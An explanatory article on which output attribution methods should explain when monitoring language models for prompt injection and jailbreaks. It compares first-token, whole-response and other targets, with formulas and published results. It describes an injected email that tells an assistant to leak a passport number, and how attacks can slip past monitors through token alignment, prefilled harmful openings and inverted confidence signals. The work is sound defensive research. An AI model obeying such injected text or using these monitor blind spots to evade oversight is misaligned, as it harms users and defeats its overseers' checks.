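# Which output an attribution should explain when monitoring generative models for manipulation

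## What an attribution explains and what an attacker controls

An attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each part of an input influenced a chosen quantity that a model computes. Researchers developed the idea mostly on classifiers. For example, a network that labels photographs takes in pixels and returns a probability for each label. An attribution for the label "dog" gives each pixel a score, which is high if the pixel pushed the network towards "dog" and near zero if it made no difference. Engineers use these scores to debug models, and a doctor could use them to see which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis. Security researchers now apply them to language models to check whether someone planted text that made the model misbehave.

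An attribution explains a single number, called its target. For a classifier, the choice of target is fairly obvious, since people usually want to know why the winning label won. A language model computes a new set of numbers for every word of its reply, and no single number is "the output". In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) says this problem arises because each piece of generated text is both an output of the model and an input to its next step. A request to explain the output can therefore mean several different questions, and the scores can differ considerably between them. An attacker makes this worse, because the text being explained is then partly the attacker's.

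### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

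Most of the arithmetic in attribution uses logarithms of these probabilities. A log-probability is zero for an event that is certain and grows more negative as the event becomes less likely; "all" has a log-probability of about −0.81. The difference between two logits is the log-odds of one token over the other, here 0.3 for "all" over "the". When only two tokens are possible, log-odds of *z* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), so log-odds of 0 mean an even chance and log-odds of 4 mean near certainty. Logits are easy to confuse with log-probabilities, but raising another token's logit lowers the log-probability of "all" without changing its logit.

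Once the model has its probabilities, the software around it picks a token. It can take the most probable one every time, which Jurafsky and Martin call greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then adds that token to the text, and the model computes a new set of logits for the next position. This loop is autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities at each step, so its log-probability is a sum:

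$$\log p(y_{1:T}\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Every term in the sum depends on both the prompt and the words the model has already written. Nguyen illustrates this with a translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". The word "black" in the prompt and the words "Le chien est" in the model's own output both help the model predict "noir". If the method scores both, the model's own words can receive much of the attribution, and an analyst may conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. It would be a serious mistake in a security monitor, because planted text could cause the first few words of a reply, those words could make the rest predictable, and the planted text would then seem to have had little influence. The remedy is to hold the response fixed and score only the input.

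Teacher forcing holds the response fixed. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as part of training, where the model predicts the next word at each position from the correct history rather than from its own earlier predictions. In attribution, an analyst feeds the model a finished response token by token and records the probability of each token. The analyst can then change the prompt and measure how probable the original response has become. Generating a new response to the changed prompt shows whether the behaviour changes, but the wording may differ for trivial reasons, and the new response's log-probability does not measure how probable the original is.

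### Two ways of computing the scores

The quickest method uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the target changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every input. Gradients can mislead because they measure sensitivity at only one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output equals *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays flat. Raising *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so *x* gets no credit. Something similar can happen when a language model is already almost certain of its next word, because the word's probability is close to 1 and a small change to any part of the input barely moves it.

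Their solution, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input that stands for the absence of the cause, such as a black image. It walks in a straight line from the baseline *x′* to the real input *x* and adds up the gradients on the way. The score of input *i* for a target *F* is

$$A_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat-spot example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the walk and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), a property called completeness. For language models, Nguyen applies the formula to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network, and uses all zeros as the baseline. The walk then passes through points that correspond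 to no real word, which is one reason to treat the results with some care.

Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that integrate gradients along a path, Integrated Gradients is the only one that gives equal scores to inputs playing equal roles. This is a strong argument for the straight-line path, but it is conditional. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that each uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Reasonable methods disagree, for example, on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat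 subjective".

Leave-one-out is more direct: remove a part of the input and record how much the target falls. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, write the score of a part *X* of the context *C*, for an output *Y*, as

$$\Delta_X=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)$$

A score of 2.3 means that including *X* made *Y* about ten times as probable. A negative score means that *X* made *Y* less probable. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a passage as influencing a response if removing it would substantially change the generation. By that definition, a gradient only approximates influence. Measuring influence directly takes one extra run of the model for every part removed.

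The tutorial for Captum, a software library for attribution, shows two problems with removing parts of a prompt. Its prompt introduces Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, and leaves the model to list his hobbies. The software then scores how much each part of the prompt contributes to a continuation about golf and hiking. Deleting "Dave" leaves a broken sentence unlike the model's usual input, so part of the change in probability may come from the broken grammar. Replacing "Dave" with "Sarah" keeps the sentence intact, but the score then reflects only the difference between those two names. The second problem arises when either of two facts is enough to produce the output. Suppose the model predicts golf if a person is a lawyer *or* lives in Palm Coast. Removing either fact alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Methods that remove parts in groups catch this,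 but they require more computation.

Choosing gradients or leave-one-out doesn't determine what the target should be. Captum accepts any text as the target, including a continuation the analyst made up, and returns scores for the whole text and for each of its tokens.

### Injections, jailbreaks and the monitor

Prompt injection is text or image content from an untrusted source that makes a model follow the attacker's aim instead of the user's. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker works through material the system takes in while running, such as web pages or documents. In a *direct* attack, the attacker is the user. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack intended to get around restrictions on what the model may produce, for instance by defeating its refusals.

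*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of indirect prompt injection. A user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages and draft replies. One message contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number to an outside address. The assistant has to read the message to do its job, and language models do not reliably separate instructions they should follow from text they should only read. If the assistant can send email, it may forward the passport number.

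OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection first on its August 2026 list for language-model applications, for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the profession had overrated the threat. OWASP advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that some injection will eventually get through, which is sound advice in either case.

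An attribution-based monitor is one way to act on that assumption. When the model produces something risky, the monitor scores the parts of the input to look for the one responsible. It can flag that part for human review, mask it, or remove it and let the model try again. The system that Kim and colleagues built runs this check when the model proposes an action with side effects, such as sending a message or writing a file. It computes a leave-one-out score for the user's request and for each piece of untrusted content. If a piece of content outweighs the request by a set margin, a second model cleans that piece, the system blanks out the reasoning that followed it, and the first model acts again. The method from He and colleagues instead runs the model a second time on a version of the outside content rewritten to read less like instructions, and blocks any proposed action that does not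 reappear.

He et al. reject the alternative of asking the model why it acted, because a model manipulated by an injection can also produce a plausible justification for the resulting action. Their reason seems decisive, so the evidence has to come from outside the model's own account.

In a jailbreak, one person writes both the harmful request and the text that gets it past the model's refusal, so the same attribution method has no innocent user request to compare with a suspicious document. The monitor has to find the passage that changed the model's response from a refusal to an answer.

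### The threat

He and colleagues assume that the attacker can put any content into the material the model retrieves, at any step and as often as needed, but cannot change the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) or the model's weights. They distinguish a realistic attacker, who knows neither the defence nor the user's task and has to write something that works in general, from an adaptive one, who knows both and keeps revising based on the system's responses. They consider the adaptive attacker unlikely in practice and use this case as a stress test.

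The defender is also limited, because many companies reach their model through a commercial interface that hides its internal states. This rules out gradients, and some interfaces also don't supply the probabilities that leave-one-out needs. Therefore, He and colleagues use only the model's inputs and outputs. Kim and colleagues compute their scores on a smaller model that they run themselves, and rely on the two models responding similarly to removals.

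In some cases, no attribution can distinguish an attack from ordinary obedience. If the user says "Complete the to-do list in this file" and an attacker can edit the file, then the file properly determines what the model does, and a high score for the file would be correct whether or not the attacker had edited it. He et al. exclude such cases from their defence.

An attacker can influence the output that an attribution is meant to explain. Someone who tampers with a photograph can change which label a classifier picks, but only from a list the designer fixed. Text planted in a language model's input can change the reply's wording, length, order and the point at which it departs from what the user wanted, while leaving the rest of the reply as it would have been. A monitor that always explains the same feature of a reply may therefore be explaining one that the attacker influenced, or one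 that the attack never affected.

A made-up model, small enough to work by hand, shows the problem. Its input has three parts, each either present (1) or absent (0): the user's request *u*, a harmless document *d*, and a piece of injected text *s*. It writes two words. At the first step it chooses between "The" and "I", and at the second between the attacker's word and a harmless one:

- first step, log-odds of "The" over "I": 4*u* + 0.5*d*
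- second step, log-odds of the attacker's word over the harmless word: −2*u* + 6*s*

With all three parts present, the log-odds are 4.5 for "The" and then 4 for the attacker's word, so the model writes the first with probability 0.989 and then the second with probability 0.982.

Both formulas are sums, so leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients (with "absent" as the baseline) agree exactly on the log-odds at each step. Real models are much more complicated, but the simplicity here rules out most of the usual explanations for a wrong attribution. If a monitor identifies the wrong part of this input as the cause, neither a flat spot nor a backup cause in the log-odds can explain the error.

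So which part is responsible for the reply? The user's request did most to produce the opening word, and the injected text had no effect on it at all. The attack begins with the very word the model would have written anyway, a situation called token alignment. At the second word the injected text pushed towards the attacker's choice while the request pushed against it. The document mattered slightly at the start and then not at all. Someone investigating the attack would want the answer *s*. Whether an attribution gives that answer depends on which number it explains, and the main candidates are these:

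- The first-token target: the logit, probability or log-probability of the first token the model generates.
- The sequence target: the log-probability of the whole response given the prompt, summed or averaged over its tokens.
- The hidden-state norm: the length of the internal vector from which the model predicts its next token.
- The contrastive target: the score of what the model produced minus the score of a stated alternative, called the foil.
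- The action target: the log-probability of a tool call that the model proposes, or whether the call survives when the input changes.

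## How much the scores change with the target

The choice between these candidates matters because attribution scores highlight different parts of the input depending on which one they explain, even on ordinary text with no attacker involved. Nguyen had a language model answer factual questions and changed only what the scores were meant to explain, keeping the model, questions and attribution method the same. The ranking of the input tokens by score changed considerably each time.

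### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that a set of attribution scores has no definite meaning until the analyst has settled five things, which together make up what he calls the Attribution Contract:

- the score, meaning the number inside the model that the method breaks down, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what the analyst holds fixed
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole response
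- the process by which the model generates text
- the features that are eligible to receive credit

A target such as "the log-probability of the first token" specifies the score and the output but leaves the other choices open. Here, holding a token fixed means that it stays in the model's input at its real value. The method doesn't remove it or move it along the path from the baseline, so the token gets no attribution score.

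The translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir" shows how much the scores depend on the question. If the analyst asks which words helped the model predict "noir" and divides the credit among all the earlier words, most of it goes to "Le chien est". Nguyen calls this a local next-token question. If the analyst explains the same word with the same score but holds the earlier French words fixed, which is a prompt-conditioned question, most of the credit goes to "black". For a span-level question, the analyst divides the log-probability of the whole French sentence among the prompt tokens only. All three answers can be correct. Someone studying how the model builds a sentence might want the local one, while someone checking a translation would want one of the others.

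The generative process is easy to overlook because most language models write from left to right. Diffusion language models instead refine a whole sequence over many passes, in no set order. They don't predict a next token, so a monitor built to explain the first token would have no target.

### What changed in the experiment

Nguyen ran the main comparison on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model used greedy decoding to answer 120 questions from the public dataset Natural Questions Open, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen then scored the prompt tokens with Integrated Gradients and ranked them. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Top-five overlap is the share of the five highest-ranked tokens that two rankings have in common.

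| What changed | Spearman correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Generated words eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three rows concern the same output token, so the only difference is how the analyst expresses the model's preference for it. Changing that expression typically replaces two or three of the top five tokens.

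The direction of this result seems reliable, but the exact numbers are less so because they come from one attribution method, one model and very short answers. Nguyen also found that Integrated Gradients scores on this model often don't add up as they should, so numerical error may account for some of the reordering. Comparing runs that have the same target but different numbers of integration steps would help show how much. None of the questions contained an attack, so the results don't show how much an attacker could make the scores for two targets differ.

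Some support comes from other methods. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) changed parts of the input and measured the effect on several scores. One was the average log-probability of the original response. The others needed only text, and most measured how similar the new response was to the original. On news summaries and short answers, the ranking from log-probability "clearly differs from the others". It also performed well when the researchers removed its top-ranked passages and measured the effect with other scores, so they recommend it wherever log-probabilities are available.

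In their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, by contrast, significantly more judged a text-similarity score to be the more faithful explanation. But people can only tell whether an explanation looks sensible, so the removal test should count for more in monitoring.

### Why the softmax reorders the input

The input's attribution scores differ depending on whether the target is the logit, log-probability or probability, even though all three rank the candidate output tokens in the same order.

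An attribution depends on how a number changes when the input changes, and the three numbers change differently. Write $z_k$ for the logit of the chosen token and $p_k$ for its probability. Since $\log p_k = z_k-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, differentiating with respect to an input $x_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}-\sum_j p_j\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i},\qquad \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i}=p_k\,\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x_i}$$

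The logit's derivative ignores every rival token. The log-probability's derivative subtracts the average change across the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability.

Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and its input has two parts, *a* and *b*, each present (1) or absent (0). The logit of "yes" is 3*a* + *b* and the logit of "no" is 3*a* − *b*. With both parts present, removing *a* lowers the logit of "yes" by 3 and removing *b* lowers it by 1, so an attribution of the logit ranks *a* first. But *a* raises both logits equally, so it has no effect on the choice between the answers. Removing *a* leaves the log-probability of "yes" unchanged, while removing *b* lowers it by about 0.57.

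This can happen in any model that ends in a softmax. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) includes a proof that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the predictions. Two models that behave identically could therefore have completely different logit attributions. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) deal with this by subtracting the vocabulary's average logit from the target logit before they assign credit, which cancels anything that raises every token's logit equally.

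The logit does have the advantage of avoiding the near-zero gradient that occurs when the model is nearly certain of a token and the two terms in the log-probability's derivative almost cancel. For image classifiers, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) therefore suggests using logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients and probabilities for path methods such as Integrated Gradients. It adds that log-probabilities, a third option, "may deserve attention".

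Integrated Gradients can rank inputs differently for probability and log-probability because it adds up gradients along a path, and the factor $p_k$ in the second formula changes along that path. Nguyen attributes the gap between the two targets to $p_k$, but at any single point this factor is the same for every input, so it couldn't change their order if it stayed constant. Suppose that along the path one input first raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, and another input then raises it to one half. In log-probability, the first input scores 6.9 and the second 6.2. In probability, the first scores about 0.001 and the second 0.499, so the order flips.

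This flip can't happen with leave-one-out, which ranks the parts by how low the target falls when each one is missing. The part whose removal lowers a probability most also lowers its logarithm most, so a monitor can use either target without changing the ranking. Switching between them would still require resetting any margin by which a suspect part has to outweigh the user's request, as in the system from Kim and colleagues, because differences in probability and in log-probability have different sizes. Switching to the raw logit could still change the ranking, as the yes-or-no example shows.

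### When the model's own words take the credit

Nguyen also measured how much attribution goes to the model's own words, which can make the prompt look unimportant (the self-attribution fallacy). When the model's earlier words could receive attribution, they got 29% of the total (ignoring signs), compared with 25% for the user's question and 10% for the system prompt. The remaining 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that opens the text, which tends to absorb attribution but carries no content.

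A monitor might clear any passage that receives less than a third of the attribution. In Nguyen's experiment, the question's average share was 25%, low enough to pass, even though the question was plainly the reason for the answer. An injected passage with the same share would also pass. Longer responses would probably make this worse, because the model's own words would make up more of the input at each later step.

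Nguyen's example is a summary containing an invented fact. The attribution map traces the fact to the summary's own preceding words, so the engineer concludes that the source document did not contribute and starts adjusting how the model generates text. But a particular passage in the document may still have caused the error. A monitor that made this mistake would leave the injected text in place, where it could affect the model again at the next step.

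Holding the model's words fixed keeps them from receiving any of the score, but the injection doesn't always receive it instead. Suppose an injected sentence raises the probability of the attacker's opening word from 1% to 90%, and the rest of the response follows from that word with or without the injection. If the monitor explains the last word and holds the earlier ones fixed, the injection scores zero. That score is correct for a prompt-conditioned question, since the injection adds nothing once the opening word is there. If the monitor explains the whole response, removing the injection lowers the log-probability by log 90, or about 4.5, all of it at the first word.

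A prompt can influence a late word in the output through the words generated before it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses this idea in an attribution method for models that read images and text. The method follows evidence through the model's intermediate reasoning as well as directly to the answer. In a maths problem from *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), scores for the final answer alone missed two prompt sentences that the solution needed, while a method that traced influence through all the generated sentences credited every important prompt sentence. Monitors face the same difficulty whenever a model reasons at length before it acts.

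### Explaining the whole distribution, or confidence

So far the target has always belonged to a particular token or response. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, offer two alternatives that don't depend on which token the model chose. Their method starts from the hidden state *y*, the internal vector that the model multiplies by a matrix *W* to get its logits. For each input token $x_t$, they compute

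$$\text{Influence}_t=\left\lVert v^{\top}\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}\right\rVert_2$$

Here *v* is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score is the furthest that a tiny change of a given size to the input token could move *y* along *v*. Because the scores are lengths, they can't show whether a token pushed the model towards something or away from it.

The choice of *v* sets the target. Semantic Scope uses the row of *W* for a chosen token, so it explains that token's logit. In one example, the logit of "liberal" depended strongly on the word "Columbia" in the prompt, and that of "conservative" on "the South". Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to *y* would change the next-token distribution the most. This direction is the leading eigenvector of $W^{\top}(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top})W$, where *p* holds the next-token probabilities. Temperature Scope uses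 the direction of *y* itself, so it explains the length of *y*, the hidden-state norm. For a given direction, a longer *y* means larger gaps between logits and a more confident prediction.

The case for explaining the whole distribution is strongest when many next words are plausible. Liu and colleagues had a model translate Dante. For "mondo", it gave "world" nearly all the probability, so it was reasonable to explain that single logit. For a difficult phrase later on, the top candidates each began a different phrasing, so the choice of which logit to explain would have been more or less arbitrary.

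The scores were tested by blanking out the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measuring the change in the correct next token's log-probability, where lower is better. With LLaMA-3.2 1B on passages from LAMBADA, a word-prediction dataset, the logit scored −1.30 and both alternatives scored −1.32, compared with −0.26 for removing random tokens. Confidence did clearly better than the logit on LAMBADA with Qwen2.5 3B (−1.55 against −1.34) and slightly worse on a translation task with Gemma-3 4B (−0.99 against −1.06).

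Liu and colleagues conclude that influence on the whole distribution is a better guide to what matters than influence on one logit. That may be right, but the test was a little unfair to token-specific targets. Semantic Scope explains the raw logit, while the test measures log-probability, which also depends on the logits of other tokens. This mismatch could account for some of the gap. A version of Semantic Scope that explained the log-probability would make the comparison fairer.

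These close results are consistent with Nguyen's low correlations, because two rankings can differ in detail while removing a tenth of the text by either ranking does similar damage. On average, the choice of target may matter less than the correlations suggest. But a monitor has to find one particular passage, and an average over 1,000 ordinary texts gives little assurance about that.

### What the software computes by default

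Many people who run an attribution use whatever target their software sets by default. For Inseq, a toolkit for text-generating models, *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* gives the default as the probability of the next token, and says that moving from logits to probabilities "doesn't affect the attribution scores". The derivatives above show that this move can change the scores, and Nguyen's correlation of 0.62 between the two suggests that it often does.

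For models that treat the prompt and the response as one stream of text, Inseq by default also scores the model's own earlier words. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, have a good reason to include these words. A model asked whether 3 + 3 equals 6 stops writing partly because it has already written "yes", and a map of the prompt alone would not show that. In a security monitor, though, this default makes the self-attribution fallacy more likely.

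With gradient methods, Inseq then takes the length of each token's score vector and rescales these lengths to sum to one at each step. This makes the map easy to read, but it discards the sign and the overall size of the effect. A planted sentence that made a word a thousand times as probable could get the same share as one that barely changed the word's probability. Users can replace the default target with the log-probability, the entropy (how spread out the probabilities are), a difference between two outputs, or a function of their own.

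Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* uses the log-probability by default. The user can switch to the probability with methods that remove or replace parts of the prompt, but gradient methods allow only the log-probability. If the user doesn't supply a response, the software generates one of up to 25 tokens and explains it.

Captum's source code suggests that it doesn't fit Nguyen's description, which groups it with Inseq as tools that typically explain individual next tokens and can assign scores to the model's own earlier words. Captum's gradient code computes scores for earlier output tokens but removes them from the result. Its code for removal methods changes only the prompt and appends the response unchanged. In both cases the user sees scores only for the prompt, and the score for the whole response is span-level.

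A third toolkit, Interpreto, has a different default from the other two. Its *API* lists the logit as standard, with probability and log-probability as options. A security team that switched toolkits and kept the default settings would change its target without meaning to, and might think the model or the attack had caused the new rankings.

Stating the target in full takes only a few sentences. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for models that reason before they answer, stores the response and sums the log-probabilities of a specified span of it. It scores only chosen tokens in the context or question. The scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the drop in the summed log-probability when the method replaces all the chosen tokens with end-of-sequence markers.

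## The case for the first token, and where it fails

The first-token target is easy to define and takes little compute. Once the model has processed its input, it has a probability for every possible first token, so a monitor can compute an attribution before the model generates anything. If the scores point to a planted passage, the monitor can remove it before the model produces any harmful text.

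Explaining the first token with gradients takes one forward pass, which the model has to make anyway, and one backward pass. Explaining a whole response takes more computation because the model has to write it first and the backward pass has to cover every token. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, timed a defence that needs only one backward pass from the first position. It took 3.50 seconds per query on average, compared with 3.28 seconds for the undefended model.

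Explaining the first token also doesn't require guessing the attacker's aim. Zhang and colleagues study doctored images that make a model produce text of the attacker's choosing. The defender doesn't know that text before the model replies, so a monitor can't explain its log-probability, which would otherwise be a natural target. The monitor can instead explain whichever first token the model gives the highest probability.

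### How much the opening token reveals

These advantages matter little unless the first token is related to the rest of the response. *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) tested how well it predicts the kind of response that follows, using about 3,000 chats of four kinds: harmful requests, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. For each chat, the study recorded the log-probabilities of all possible first tokens, and a simple classifier guessed the chat's kind from the three chats with the most similar log-probabilities. On three small open models, the classifier was right at least 99.4% of the time. With GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose interfaces reveal only the 20 most probable tokens, it was right 97.4% and 97.9% of the time.

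These results are a little less impressive than they look. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled a chat as a refusal if its request came from a dataset of harmful prompts, regardless of how the model replied, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise harmful topics. Another of their tests helps to rule this out. They asked for a Black Forest cake recipe with and without a system prompt that forbade the model to give one, and the prohibition moved the first-token log-probabilities towards those of refusals. The topic was the same both times, so it can't explain the shift. But the harmful requests had no jailbreak text around them, which makes them easier than the cases a monitor has to catch.

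A monitor can often learn much about a reply from a single word. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most probable first token was "Here", at 0.26. Since "I" usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot", an attribution for it should show which parts of the input made a refusal more likely.

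### Why safety training acts on the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gave good evidence that this concentration at the start was a general effect of safety training. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, could already continue a refusal and only lacked the tendency to start one. When Qi, Panda and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

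Qi and colleagues also compared trained and base models token by token on a fixed set of harmful answers. Their predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on, so the training gave weaker protection once a harmful answer had begun. As the researchers forced more tokens of a harmful answer into the start of the reply, the trained models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

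In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace this pattern to the softmax. Safety training follows the gradients of the log-probabilities of refusal text. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest, and the gradient is small where its predictions are confident. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the squared norm of the softmax's matrix of derivatives is below 2ε. Training therefore mostly changes the early tokens. Their measurements support a weaker version of this account, since next-token probabilities in two Llama models rose sharply after the opening but levelled off well short of certainty.

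The 2024 finding is a weaker guide to current models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence for shallow alignment holds in selected models and settings but doesn't establish a universal rule. Developers can also train models to suppress unsafe tokens well into the response, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) does with a staged method. At positions 20 to 100, the paper's measure of suppression averaged 9.0 across three models with this method, compared with 3.3 with standard preference training.

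In some newer models, the decision comes after the first token. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation and then a decision token. The difference between the trained and untrained models is spread over the assessment and peaks around the decision. An attribution for the first token would explain how the assessment begins, which may have little to do with the decision.

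Reasoning models pose the same problem, because they think at length before they answer. Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty thinking section so that the next token belonged to the answer, and their classifier then reached 99.8% accuracy on both reasoning models they tried. But a monitor that did this would explain the answer the model would give without thinking, so it could miss an injection that takes effect only during the thinking.

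Even in an ordinary refusal, the first token may not express the refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) follows ten refusals by Qwen2.5-7B token by token. The word "sorry" comes third, and the token that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot", comes seventh. An opening like "I" could begin either "I'm sorry, but I cannot" or "I can help with that".

### Detecting jailbreaks from the first token

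Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, built a jailbreak detector from the probability of the model's most likely first token. They reasoned that a jailbreak creates a conflict between answering and refusing, which should make the model less confident. Their detector adds a short instruction to the prompt, such as "You are a good Assistant", and divides the logits by a constant to make overconfident predictions easier to compare. It then flags prompts for which the first token's probability is low.

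They also used gradients on Vicuna 7B to measure what share of the total attribution went to the added instruction. This share tended to be higher for benign prompts than for jailbreaks, and the gap was wider when the target was the first token than when it was an average over the first five or ten. The first-token target therefore separated attacks from ordinary prompts better than the longer targets did.

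This is real evidence for the first token, but it concerns how much influence the added instruction had, and doesn't show that the scores could be used to find the jailbreak text. Prompt length may also account for part of the difference. Chen and colleagues multiply the instruction's share by the square root of the ratio of total length to instruction length, which corrects only partly for long prompts. If every token had equal influence, a six-token instruction would score 0.45 in a 30-token input and 0.10 in a 600-token one. Some jailbreaks run to hundreds of words. But length wouldn't obviously explain why the gap was widest at the first token.

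Confidence alone was much less reliable. Chen and colleagues report the AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random jailbreak as more suspicious than a random benign prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In these examples, the GCG attack appends an optimised string of mostly unreadable text, and the AutoDAN attack evolves readable prompts.

| Model and attack | First-token confidence alone | With the added instruction |
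|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, GCG | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llama2-7B, AutoDAN | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN | 0.05 | 0.94 |

An AUC of 0.03 means that the signal was strong but reversed, with Vicuna nearly always *more* confident on the jailbreaks. A likely reason is that many optimised attacks, as Qi and colleagues note, work by making an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" more probable. If the attack succeeds fully, the model assigns a very high probability to its first word. A defender would need to know the signal's direction in advance for each model and attack, and the attacker can partly control that direction.

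Looking at more tokens doesn't reliably fix the detector. When Chen and colleagues averaged the confidence over up to ten tokens, detection improved for some models and attacks but became considerably worse for AutoDAN.

### When the attacker's response starts the same way

All this evidence concerns attacks that change how a reply begins, but many attacks don't need to. Zhang and colleagues identified token alignment as a problem for attribution while trying to find which parts of a doctored image an attack depends on. A vision-language model turns an image into a list of vectors, one for each small region. The attacker may alter pixels all over the image, but the attack usually depends on only a few of the vectors. When the researchers set a short run of vectors to zero, the attack failed if the run covered those few and otherwise worked almost as well as before.

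The obvious way to find the important vectors is to compute the gradient of the first token's log-probability with respect to each one. Theorem 4.2 of the paper is meant to show why this fails under token alignment. Write $e_j$ for the vector of region $j$, $\tau$ for the token the model would write first given the clean image, and $t_1$ for the first token of the attacker's text. With $x$ for the user's prompt, the theorem states that

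$$\nabla_{e_j}\log p(t_1\mid x,\text{doctored})=\nabla_{e_j}\log p(\tau\mid x,\text{clean})+O(\epsilon)$$

The last term stands for an error that shrinks in proportion to the size of the attack, ε. The attribution for the doctored image is therefore almost the same as the one for the clean image, so it can't reveal the doctoring. The proof needs four assumptions:

- **High confidence:** given the clean image, the model assigns $\tau$ a probability close to 1.
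- **Token alignment:** the attacker's text begins with that same token, so $t_1=\tau$.
- **Small perturbation:** the attack moves the image vectors by a distance of at most ε.
- **Smoothness:** the log-probability has continuous second derivatives near the clean image, and they are bounded.

High confidence is plausible only for some inputs. Llama-3's 0.95 for "I" comes close, but its 0.26 for "Here" on harmless requests does not, and an injection will often accompany a harmless request. Token alignment depends on what the attacker wants the model to write. It holds easily when an injection leaves an opening like "The" in place and changes what follows, but it fails when a jailbreak replaces "I cannot" with "Sure", which is where a first-token target should do well.

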